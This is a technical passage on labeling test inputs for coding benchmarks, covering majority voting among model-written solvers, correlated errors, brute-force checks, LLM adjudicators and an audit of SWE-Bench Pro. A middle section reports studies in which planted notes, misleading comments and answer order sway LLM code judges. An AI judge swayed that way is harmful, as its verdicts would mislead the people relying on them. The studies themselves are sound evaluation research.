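The searched inputs helped on all five benchmarks, though hardly at all on OJBench. When a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, the gain over random inputs on OJBench was 4.4 points.

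These figures measure how well voting chooses a program, but voting is less reliable for labeling inputs. Even faulty programs print the right answer on an easy input, so the label is correct. When an input separates correct programs from faulty ones, some of the voters must be wrong, and the label is wrong if their answer wins the vote. Voting is therefore most likely to fail on the inputs that make the best tests.

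A pipeline can reduce this risk by looking for small inputs on which the programs disagree before it votes on large ones, because a brute-force solver can settle the small cases. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the task is to repeatedly remove two neighboring numbers from a list, score the difference between them, and get the highest total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had both passed the benchmark's tests printed 159 and 167. There are only 48 ways to remove three pairs in turn from seven numbers, so a brute-force solver would immediately find that the best total is 159. The pipeline would then exclude the program that printed 167 from votes on large inputs.

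## Errors that several solvers share

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of solutions from 4 to 16, label accuracy barely rose, which suggests that many of the solutions were wrong in the same way. Engineers who run several versions of a program side by side have studied this problem since the 1980s, and much of what they learned applies to solvers written by language models.

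### Why independently written programs fail together

Two programmers can work without contact and still fail on the same input, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the consequences in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985).

Suppose 1% of the test inputs for the largest-sum problem are all-negative lists, and half of all programmers make the mistake of starting their best sum at 0, but no other mistakes. A randomly chosen program then has a 0.5% chance of failing on a random input. If failures were independent, two programs would have a 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, chance of both failing. But on an all-negative list, each program has a 50% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 25%. Over all inputs, that chance is 0.25%, a hundred times what it would be if failures were independent.

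To generalize this, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally likely to defeat a random program. Otherwise, programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors never copied or spoke to each other.

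Difficulty here means the share of programs that fail on an input. A difficult input can still be easy for a person. For example, anyone can find the largest sum of −3, −1, −2 by hand.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program passed 200 random acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with a trusted program's.

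Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed.

In one of the shared faults, several programmers compared the cosines of angles, although the specification required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with exact numbers, but they sometimes gave different results at the limited precision the task prescribed.

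By the same counts, a single randomly chosen program fails on about 700 of the million tests. If three of the 27 programs vote, at least two of them fail on about 37 tests, compared with about one if their failures were independent. Voting would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of 19, rather than the factor of over 600 expected under independence.

Critics of the experiment, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, argued that a stricter development process would have prevented many of the shared faults. His group's study of six flight-control programs, each in a different language, found few faults that two programs shared. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that programs fail independently and had never claimed that voting was useless. In 1991, a larger experiment led by Eckhardt used 20 programs that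 60 programmers at four universities had written and validated. It also found more joint failures than would occur if the programs failed independently.

A better process can remove some shared faults, and three programs were much more reliable than one, but the critics' remedy is hard to apply here. The 27 programs had already passed 200 random tests each, which is similar to what the trusted pool has to pass in UniCode, and their remaining failures were still far from independent.

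### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose that on 5% of problems, each solver makes the same mistake with probability 0.8, and on the other 95%, each solver errs with probability 0.1. Within each group of problems, the solvers err independently, and in the worst case all the wrong ones print the same output. Their average error rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%. The table compares a majority vote among these solvers with one among solvers with the same average error rate that err independently on every problem.

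| Votes | Wrong majority, shared errors | Wrong majority, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 0.35% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 0.03% |

With fifteen votes, the error rate is about 170 times what it would be if the solvers' errors were independent. Voting removes nearly all the errors on the ordinary problems, but on the hard ones the majority is almost always wrong, and adding votes makes a wrong majority even more likely. The error rate therefore stays at about 5% however many solvers vote.

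The size of the majority does little to reveal a shared error. On a hard problem, about twelve of the fifteen solvers print the same wrong output, and because the majority is so large, the case never goes to the adjudicator.

A common way to summarize such dependence is the effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of solvers and r is the average correlation between two solvers' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the solvers always err together. The formula comes from comparing variances: the average of n equally correlated votes varies as much as the average of this many independent ones. Eight solvers with r = 0.5 provide 8/4.5, or about 1.8, effective votes. Even a thousand such solvers would provide fewer than two, because the formula can never exceed 1/r.

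*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models provided about 2.2 effective votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so the figures for programs could be better.

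The effective number of votes can also overstate how accurate a majority vote is. In the mixture example, r is only about 0.2, so the formula gives at most five effective votes. A majority of five independent votes would be wrong 2.0% of the time, but the actual error rate never falls below about 5%. Because r is an average over pairs, it can be the same whether solvers' errors are mildly correlated on every problem or nearly all solvers fail on a small group of problems.

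Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often a whole group of models fails together, and compared predicted and actual failure rates for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

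In Chen's experiment on code, graded by running the programs, all the models failed on the same 7.9% of problems, so no vote between their answers could have been right on more than 92.1%. On the problems they all failed, a vote could produce a wrong label, or no label if the programs failed in different ways and left no majority. Some of these problems may also have had faulty tests, which every correct program would fail.

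### How often language models make the same mistake

For a vote, it matters whether solvers give the same wrong answer, not just whether they fail on the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong.

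| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

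These percentages don't carry over directly to programs. On a multiple-choice question, two models that guess will sometimes pick the same wrong option. Wrong programs rarely give the same output by luck unless the answer is yes or no, so identical wrong numbers usually have a common cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how similarity changes with ability. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

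CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions, and they would choose the same wrong option on another 0.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 64.4%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is 11.6/35.6, or about 0.33. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would have, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices.)

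Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easy ones, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Replacing weak solvers with stronger ones reduces mistakes, which usually outweighs any loss of diversity, but the mistakes that remain are more likely to win the vote. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested programs.

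### Evidence from the labeling pipelines

Newly generated problems can cause a shared error that old ones may not, because the solvers may all know the seed problem and return to its logic, as the seven strict candidates did in the subsequence example. This seed-problem regression can affect models from different companies at once. In the case studies by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini made the same mistake on the palindrome problem, and Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama made the same one on the largest-product problem. All these models have presumably seen many of the same published solutions, so a majority of a mixed pool can still give the seed's answer.

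The case studies don't establish how common this is. Zheng and colleagues also generated 132 new problems from older LiveCodeBench problems that models had done well on. Some models still did well when only the story changed, but scores fell sharply when the underlying task changed. They then altered 68 problems a second time, and scores fell by another 7.9% on average, generally less than the first drop. They suggest that the first change had already removed the benefit of memorized solutions. That would fit seed-problem regression, but the second drop could also be smaller because lower scores have less room to fall.

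The brute-force check is UniCode's main defense against such errors. Zheng and colleagues report that it reduced correlated failures, where several models share a logical flaw, from 18.7% to 5.2%. They don't say what these are percentages of. The base could be problems, test inputs or groups of solvers, and the figures would mean very different things in each case.

The 18.7% figure is probably not the share of problems whose suites had a wrong label. A wrong label rejects every correct program, so if 18.7% of the suites had one, suite correctness could be at most about 81%, but it measured 86.7% without the filter. Both numbers could still fit that reading if the pipeline had discarded many of the bad suites before correctness was measured. The safest reading is that whatever the researchers counted fell by 72%. That drop was measured on 80 existing problems written by people, not on variants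 of seed problems, so it doesn't directly show how well the check catches seed-problem regression.

A reduction of this size is plausible because the check can remove errors that adding more votes can't. In the mixture example, suppose small inputs expose the shared mistake on three-quarters of the hard problems. On those problems, the check excludes the wrong solvers and leaves the correct ones, about three of the fifteen. The majority is then usually right, so the lower limit on the error rate drops from 5% to about 1.25%.

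Wu and colleagues tried mixing models instead. On 500 problems, a pool of four solutions from two model families labeled 92.55% of the inputs correctly, compared with 89.91% for four solutions from a single model. If both figures are right, mixing removed about a quarter of the errors without adding any votes. In the same group's results, using 16 solutions from one model instead of 4 removed only about an eighth of the errors.

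But in the pool-size experiment, the same single model reached 94.39% with four solutions, which is higher than the mixed pool's result. Different problem selections could explain some of the gap between the two single-model figures. If each problem's labels are either all right or all wrong, an accuracy near 90% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The result is encouraging, but confirming it would require testing both pools on the same problems, with several samples of each pool.

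### When the models agree and the answer key is wrong

When several solvers agree on an answer that differs from the trusted one, their agreement is sometimes evidence that the trusted answer is wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions, in a December 2026 preprint. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports the results. Twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answered 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve gave the same answer, and it differed from the official key.

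The answer key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. MMLU-Redux, an expert review that *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced, had already found 34 of these errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose a third answer.

There were no confirmed cases where all twelve models made the same mistake and the answer key was right, although six disputes remain open. This is strong evidence that modern models don't constantly share errors, at least on questions of this kind.

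However, the test can't detect an error when all twelve models give the same wrong answer as the key, because there is no dispute to investigate. It also missed 51 (60%) of the 85 keys in the comparison that MMLU-Redux had corrected, because the models didn't all agree on a different answer.

There are also reasons not to expect a vote on a new coding problem to be as reliable. MMLU consists of short questions that strong models mostly answer correctly, while a coding benchmark needs problems near the limit of what they can do. Unanimity among twelve models is a much stricter condition than a majority of a small pool. The disputes were also unusual in that an independent answer key existed and people could check both sides.

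*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) found both kinds of mistake in a different field. Twelve models and one human reader looked for debt covenants, which are conditions attached to loans, in company filings. All twelve models agreed on 67.8% of the documents, and the reader disagreed with them on 11 of those. A second look at the 11 found seven errors by the reader, two covenants that all twelve models had missed, and two unclear cases. The study also suggests that the wording of the shared prompt caused some of the models' shared mislabeling. An unclear problem statement can likewise lead several solvers to make the same error.

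Wrong keys also complicate studies of shared errors. If a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will look as if they made the same mistake. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and two models err independently on 10% of the questions. Both models would actually be right on more than half of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that err on 40% of the questions, the share would be only about 4%. Wrong keys could therefore make errors seem more similar as models improve, even if nothing else changes.

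This probably explains only part of what Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, since most of their models made many real mistakes. It matters more for current models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) describes an expert review of six physics benchmarks, in which faulty keys, graders or questions accounted for most of the audited answers marked wrong. After corrections and the removal of flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one of the benchmarks rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

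These results are another reason for a labeling pipeline to recheck the brute-force solver when many excluded candidates agree on a different output, but they do not justify accepting that output without the check.

### Making the solvers' errors differ

Using models from different families has been measured more than any other remedy, and the benefit is small. In Kim and colleagues' data, being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On a mixture of general questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

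Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested more directly whether using models from different families reduces shared errors. They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and used small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

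The reason is simple arithmetic. If two solvers each err with probability p and their errors have correlation r, both err with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and lowering p to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. A more accurate solver from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different family. When two solvers are equally accurate, the one from a different family is still better.

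Using different algorithms has stronger theoretical support. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed by different methods. If one method fails mostly on inputs that the other handles well, the two can fail together even less often than programs that fail independently. Pairing a brute-force solver with a fast program comes closest to this condition, because a false shortcut affects only the fast program. Measurements also support this pairing, since the brute-force check raised UniCode's suite correctness by 7.1 points.

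The fast programs probably use the same algorithm unless someone asks for different ones. In the FrontierSmith comparison, most pairs of solutions to hard HardTests problems used the same algorithm. Asking one solver for a greedy method and another for dynamic programming, which builds the answer from solutions to smaller subproblems, might make them less likely to share mistakes. But some problems have only one method that is fast enough, and nobody seems to have measured how asking for different methods affects label accuracy.

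Using different programming languages is likely to help only with certain faults. Python's integers don't overflow, so a Python solver can expose an overflow that several C++ programs share, but changing the language won't correct a misread rule. *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the faults in the 27 programs and judged from them that using different languages would not have had a major effect on the correlated failures. It did not test this with a new experiment.

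Restating the problem differently for each solver is meant to reduce shared misreadings. If one version says "a run of one or more neighboring numbers" and another says "a non-empty block of the list", solvers are less likely to misread the same phrase. Kohli's panel still had only about two effective votes under each of three prompts, but all nine models received the same prompt each time, so this didn't test giving different prompts to different models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, in which changing the prompt or the sampling settings didn't make one model's code more varied. A restatement can also change the problem, as it did in 4.2% of the statements that Sayeedi and colleagues' annotators reviewed. It is safest to compare solvers given different restatements on small inputs before any of them vote.

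A pipeline can also check for remaining shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. In one illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of these pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other four errors because the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is consistent.

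The same idea works for large test inputs through metamorphic checks, such as comparing the voted labels for a list and its reverse. Reversal can't expose a pool that prints 0 for every all-negative list, but a check on one-number lists can. Adding 1,000 to the number must raise the answer by 1,000. When the number changes from −500 to 500, the faulty pool's answer rises only from 0 to 500.

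## Letting a language model decide disagreements

When a vote gives no strict majority, UniCode uses a language model to choose between the two most common outputs, and discards the input if the model doesn't reach a decisive judgment. Zheng and colleagues don't make clear which model did this. They give OpenAI's o4-mini as an example when they describe the step, but later name o4-mini as the main problem generator and DeepSeek's deepseek-r1 as the adjudicator. The choice matters because o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 20.3% of UniCode's hard problems at the first attempt, while deepseek-r1 solved 5.1%. But deepseek-r1 didn't write most of the problems, so it may be less likely to repeat the generator's misreadings of them.

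Zheng and colleagues don't define "decisive" or print the adjudicator's prompt, although they print many of their others. They also don't report how often the vote failed or how often the adjudicator was right. Anyone who copies the step should record all four of these things.

### Why these cases are hard

Only the harder inputs remain after the vote. Every program in the trusted pool passed the brute-force check, so if two of them disagree, at least one has a fault that the small inputs didn't expose. The contested input may contain 200,000 numbers. A model can't reliably trace a program through that many steps by reading, and the input may not fit in the prompt. Outputs such as 81,250 and 81,249 also look equally plausible.

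UniCode's adjudicator chooses between the two most common outputs, but both may be wrong. If nine programs split four, three and two, the smallest group could be correct, but the adjudicator never receives its output. Suppose the correct output is among the top two in 85% of contested cases, and the adjudicator picks it in 80% of those. If the adjudicator always chooses one of the two, only 68% of its labels are correct.

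Some splits have causes other than wrong answers. If four of nine programs print the same output and five run out of time, there is no strict majority, but there is no second output to compare either. The pipeline should give the five more time before it asks a model. If a problem has several correct answers, or its statement can be read in two ways, the adjudicator has no single right output to choose.

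### Four things an adjudicator can do

An adjudicator can do more than pick an output. This table goes from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Task | What the model works from | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an output | Statement, input and both outputs | The model's opinion |
| Compare the programs | The code behind each output as well | A bug the model believes it has found |
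| Find a small input on which the programs differ | The code and a way to run it | The brute-force solver's output on that input |
| Write a new solver | The statement alone | The new program's output on the contested input |

UniCode's rule, as described, uses the weakest of these. Comparing the programs is better because the model can point to a particular line. It can misread that line, but the pipeline can check its claim with a small input on which the programs differ.

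A new solver can be stronger still if it uses a simple method, like the all-pairs program for the longest non-decreasing subsequence. It can be slow because it only has to run once. It can also show that both outputs are wrong. The model should write the solver without seeing either output, and the solver should pass the brute-force check like any other candidate. Another fast program adds only one more vote and may share the other programs' errors.

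### Reducing a disagreement to a small input

Suppose the small inputs for the subsequence problem contained no equal numbers, so three of the six programs in the trusted pool still follow the seed problem's strict rule. On a list of 100,000 numbers with many repeats, the vote splits three to three.

A short script can shrink this list. It deletes part of the list, runs one program from each group on the rest, and keeps the deletion only if the outputs still differ. After many deletions, eight numbers might be left:

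| Deletion tried | Remaining list | Strict program | Non-decreasing program | Keep the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 4, 9, 2, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Last four numbers | 4, 9, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| First four numbers | 7, 1, 8, 3 | 2 | 2 | No |
| First two numbers | 2, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Last three numbers | 2, 2, 7 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Last number | 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
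| One of the 2s | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |

The result is the list 2, 2. A brute-force solver has only four selections to try, finds that both numbers can be kept, and prints 2. The strict programs are therefore wrong, and a person can confirm this from the problem statement in a few seconds.

The brute-force solver is essential here because, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict*, an input on which two programs disagree doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the brute-force output matches neither program's output, both programs are faulty. If it matches one, that program has passed one more test but could still be wrong on the large input.

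So the pipeline should do more than label the contested input with the winner's output. It should add lists containing equal numbers to the small inputs, filter every candidate again, and repeat the votes on all the large inputs, because the strict programs voted on those too.

Every shortened input must still pass the validator, and deleting even one link can make an input invalid if the problem requires a connected network. Sometimes the two programs' outputs stop differing while the input is still too large for exhaustive search. The size at which this happens can be a clue. If the outputs match until the sum passes the 32-bit limit, one of the programs is almost certainly overflowing, and running it with a wider integer type will show this.

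When the pipeline can't shrink an input any further, it can search for new small inputs instead. A model can read both programs and suggest where they might differ. Ma and colleagues trained a model to do something similar.

### Judges that only read

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares answers. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 LLM judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems. Each pair had one right and one wrong answer, and the judge had to pick the right one without running any code. The judges saw every pair twice, once in each order, and guessing would score 50%.

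One of the three tasks closely resembles choosing an output. The judge sees a problem statement and two test cases, each with an input and an output, and picks the one whose output is correct. In another task, it chooses between two programs. Here are the results for four of the judges.

| Judge | Programs, all | Programs, hard | Test cases, all | Test cases, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 62.2% | 79.5% | 69.2% |
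| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 56.3% | 77.3% | 64.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 49.3% | 74.1% | 59.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 43.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score on both tasks, but it chose the wrong test case about one time in five. Scores on hard pairs are low partly because Jiang and colleagues classified pairs by how many strong judges got them right. Current models would do better. But models had worked out the outputs in these test cases directly, so the inputs were presumably short. A contested input with 200,000 numbers would be harder to judge.

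Reversing the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever answer came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. The conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that variable names and misleading comments also affected every model. Deleting comments is a reasonable precaution, since it lowered average accuracy by only about one point in the 2025 experiments.

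Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used the same pairs to test how irrelevant remarks affect LLM judges. They left the answers unchanged but added a note about each one to the prompt, for example that the first was "a refined revision" of the second. With no note, a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, identified the correct test case 62% of the time when it came first and 38% when it came second. When the note called the first answer refined, the first figure rose to 88% and the second fell to 13%, so the model was mostly following the note.

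A stronger GPT model was affected too. When the correct test case came first, its accuracy was 77.5% without a note. Accuracy fell to 62.5% with a note attributing that test case to a well-known model and the other to an anonymous system, and to 62.8% with a note claiming that 90% of developers preferred the first answer's style. Both notes favored the correct answer, yet the judge chose it less often. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this model with the order reversed, so part of the effect could depend on position.

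These results suggest that the pipeline should hide from the adjudicator how many votes each output received and which model wrote each program. It should also present the outputs in both orders and count the case as undecided if the adjudicator's answer changes. This removes many arbitrary choices, although an adjudicator can also be consistently wrong.

A judge can also fail to answer in a usable form. In one configuration that Zhao and colleagues tried, a general Qwen model gave a properly formatted verdict on only about 44% of the inputs. A pipeline that treats badly formatted replies as "no decision" will discard tests for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

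### Do judges favor their own code?

An adjudicator from the same family as one of the solvers might favor that solver's program. *Style, Not Self* (2026) compared judges' choices with those of a neutral model, without telling the judges who had written the code. Claude chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 76% of the time, but Gemini, the neutral judge, also chose Claude's 70% of the time. DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. Claude's solutions had more documentation than DeepSeek's, which were terse. Once the code was in a uniform style, no judge showed a significant preference for its own solutions.

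*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a much smaller check, which compared GPT-5's scores with Claude Sonnet's on 30 pieces of work. GPT-5 scored code from all three companies higher than Sonnet did, by 0.67 points for Anthropic's code and 1.08 for Google's. The paper interprets this as evidence against favoritism. But the gap would also be smallest on Anthropic's code if Sonnet mildly favored it, and 30 cases are too few to tell whether it did.

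A more serious problem is that the adjudicator can share the solvers' errors, which a uniform style doesn't fix. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Models also accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar. This is a good reason to choose an adjudicator from a family that supplied none of the solvers, as long as it is strong enough for the job.

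### Judges that can run programs

Deng and colleagues tested what a judge gains from running code. They collected 900 programs, a third of them correct, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The judge could write and run its own tests but couldn't see the official tests or a reference solution. It had to accept or reject each program and support most rejections with a counterexample, a valid input on which the program fails. They also used two sets of faulty programs from another contest site to measure how often judges found counterexamples.

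Here are the results for one model, Qwen3.6-35B. The counterexamples column covers the faulty programs from both sites, and the other two columns cover the Olympiad programs.

| Setup | Faulty programs with a working counterexample | Correct verdicts, all programs | Correct verdicts, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 16.1% | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| With tools | 40.6% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
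| With tools, after training | 62.7% | 87.4% | 84.5% |

Before training, tools more than doubled the number of counterexamples but barely improved the verdicts on harder problems. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 66.7% on those problems, since two-thirds of the programs were wrong. A pipeline could still use this judge by ignoring its verdicts and keeping only counterexamples that work.

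In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correctly accepting or rejecting programs. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate problems stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final training, they gave the model 0.05 points for a correct rejection alone and 0.75 for an input that broke the program.

Three competitive programmers also reviewed 400 of the trained judge's explanations. For programs that could compile, the judge supplied a working counterexample with 71.6% of the correct explanations but only 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. A convincing explanation without a working counterexample therefore deserves little trust. The lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a judge can fail to find one even when the program is wrong.

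Stronger models need tools less. The best one in the comparison gave correct verdicts 90.8% of the time on the harder Olympiad problems by reading alone, and found counterexamples for 92.0% of the faulty programs. About one verdict in eleven was still wrong, which is too many if each verdict is used as a label.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found that superficial features still misled judges that had to write test cases, without running them, before they scored the code.

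A judge that reviews the two programs separately may also reject both. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of Verilog hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If an adjudicator declares both programs wrong, the pipeline should require a counterexample for each before accepting the verdict.

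Deng and colleagues confirmed counterexamples with a reference solution, which can handle inputs of any permitted size. New problems have no reference solution, so the judge has to find a counterexample small enough for the brute-force solver to check, and it may succeed less often.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a larger example of model-led review. It covers SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can add features to existing software and which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

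The review had several parts:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. Agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run tests, inspect the surrounding software and study how models had failed.
3. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment.
4. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the statement, tests and reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis.

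The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agent review's categories in 74% of cases. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

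This is good evidence that models can find suspicious tasks at scale, since "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. But the engineers knew that the filter had flagged these tasks, which may have made them more suspicious. They also didn't review the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken ones the filter missed. If all 200 tasks from the agent review are among the engineers' 249, that review missed about a fifth of the broken tasks it examined.

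A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI can count a task as broken for having weak tests even if the task is solvable.

The agents in OpenAI's audit also had an easier job than UniCode's adjudicator. They had a reference solution, could run the software, and left the final decision to a person. The audit therefore supports using models to find and investigate doubtful cases, but provides little evidence of how accurately a model chooses labels by itself.

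### Adjudicate or discard

Suppose a suite has 50 inputs, three of them contested, and an adjudicator is right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all three labels are right is 0.8³, or about 51%. Nearly half of such suites would therefore contain a wrong label and reject every correct program. If the same fault caused all three disagreements, the adjudicator would probably get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the risk would be closer to 20%. With independent errors, keeping the risk below 5% would require an adjudicator that is right at least 98.3% of the time.

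Discarding leaves 47 tests, which makes it much safer by this calculation, but the discarded inputs aren't a random sample. In the subsequence example, the pool splits on the large inputs whose equal numbers affect the answer. If the pipeline discards all of them and the small inputs contain no equal numbers, the finished suite can't detect a solution that uses the strict rule. A model that has memorized the seed problem would then get full marks on a variant designed to catch it.

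An adjudicator can reduce its errors by declining to decide some cases. Jiang and colleagues also had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, and many pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B gave the two programs different scores in 53% of pairs and favored the correct one in 86% of those, compared with 77% when it had to choose every time. But DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right in only 40% of the pairs it didn't tie. A pipeline should therefore test whether a model declines the cases it would otherwise get wrong, using disputed inputs from old problems with trusted solutions.

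Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, studied a system that compares two programs by breaking the judgment into small claims and checking each one. It often asked the same questions about both programs, so the answers couldn't separate them. When Aly and colleagues made the system decline those cases, its accuracy rose from 20.7% to 36.9% on the remaining half. The same underlying model, asked directly, was right on 73.4% of all cases, so a more elaborate procedure isn't necessarily better. In adjudication, a check that both outputs pass, such as whether each is a positive whole number, doesn't help the model choose between them.

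In UniCode's own tests, adjudication raised suite correctness by less than one percentage point, so a pipeline loses little by being strict about when to accept a verdict. The following order avoids most of the choice between a risky label and a lost test:

1. Rerun programs that timed out, and check whether both outputs could be correct.
2. Shrink the contested input, or search for a small one on which the programs differ. Run the brute-force solver on it.
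3. If this exposes a faulty program, add the small input to the suite, filter the pool again and repeat the votes.
4. If no small input separates the programs, have a model from another family write a new solver, preferably a slow and simple one.
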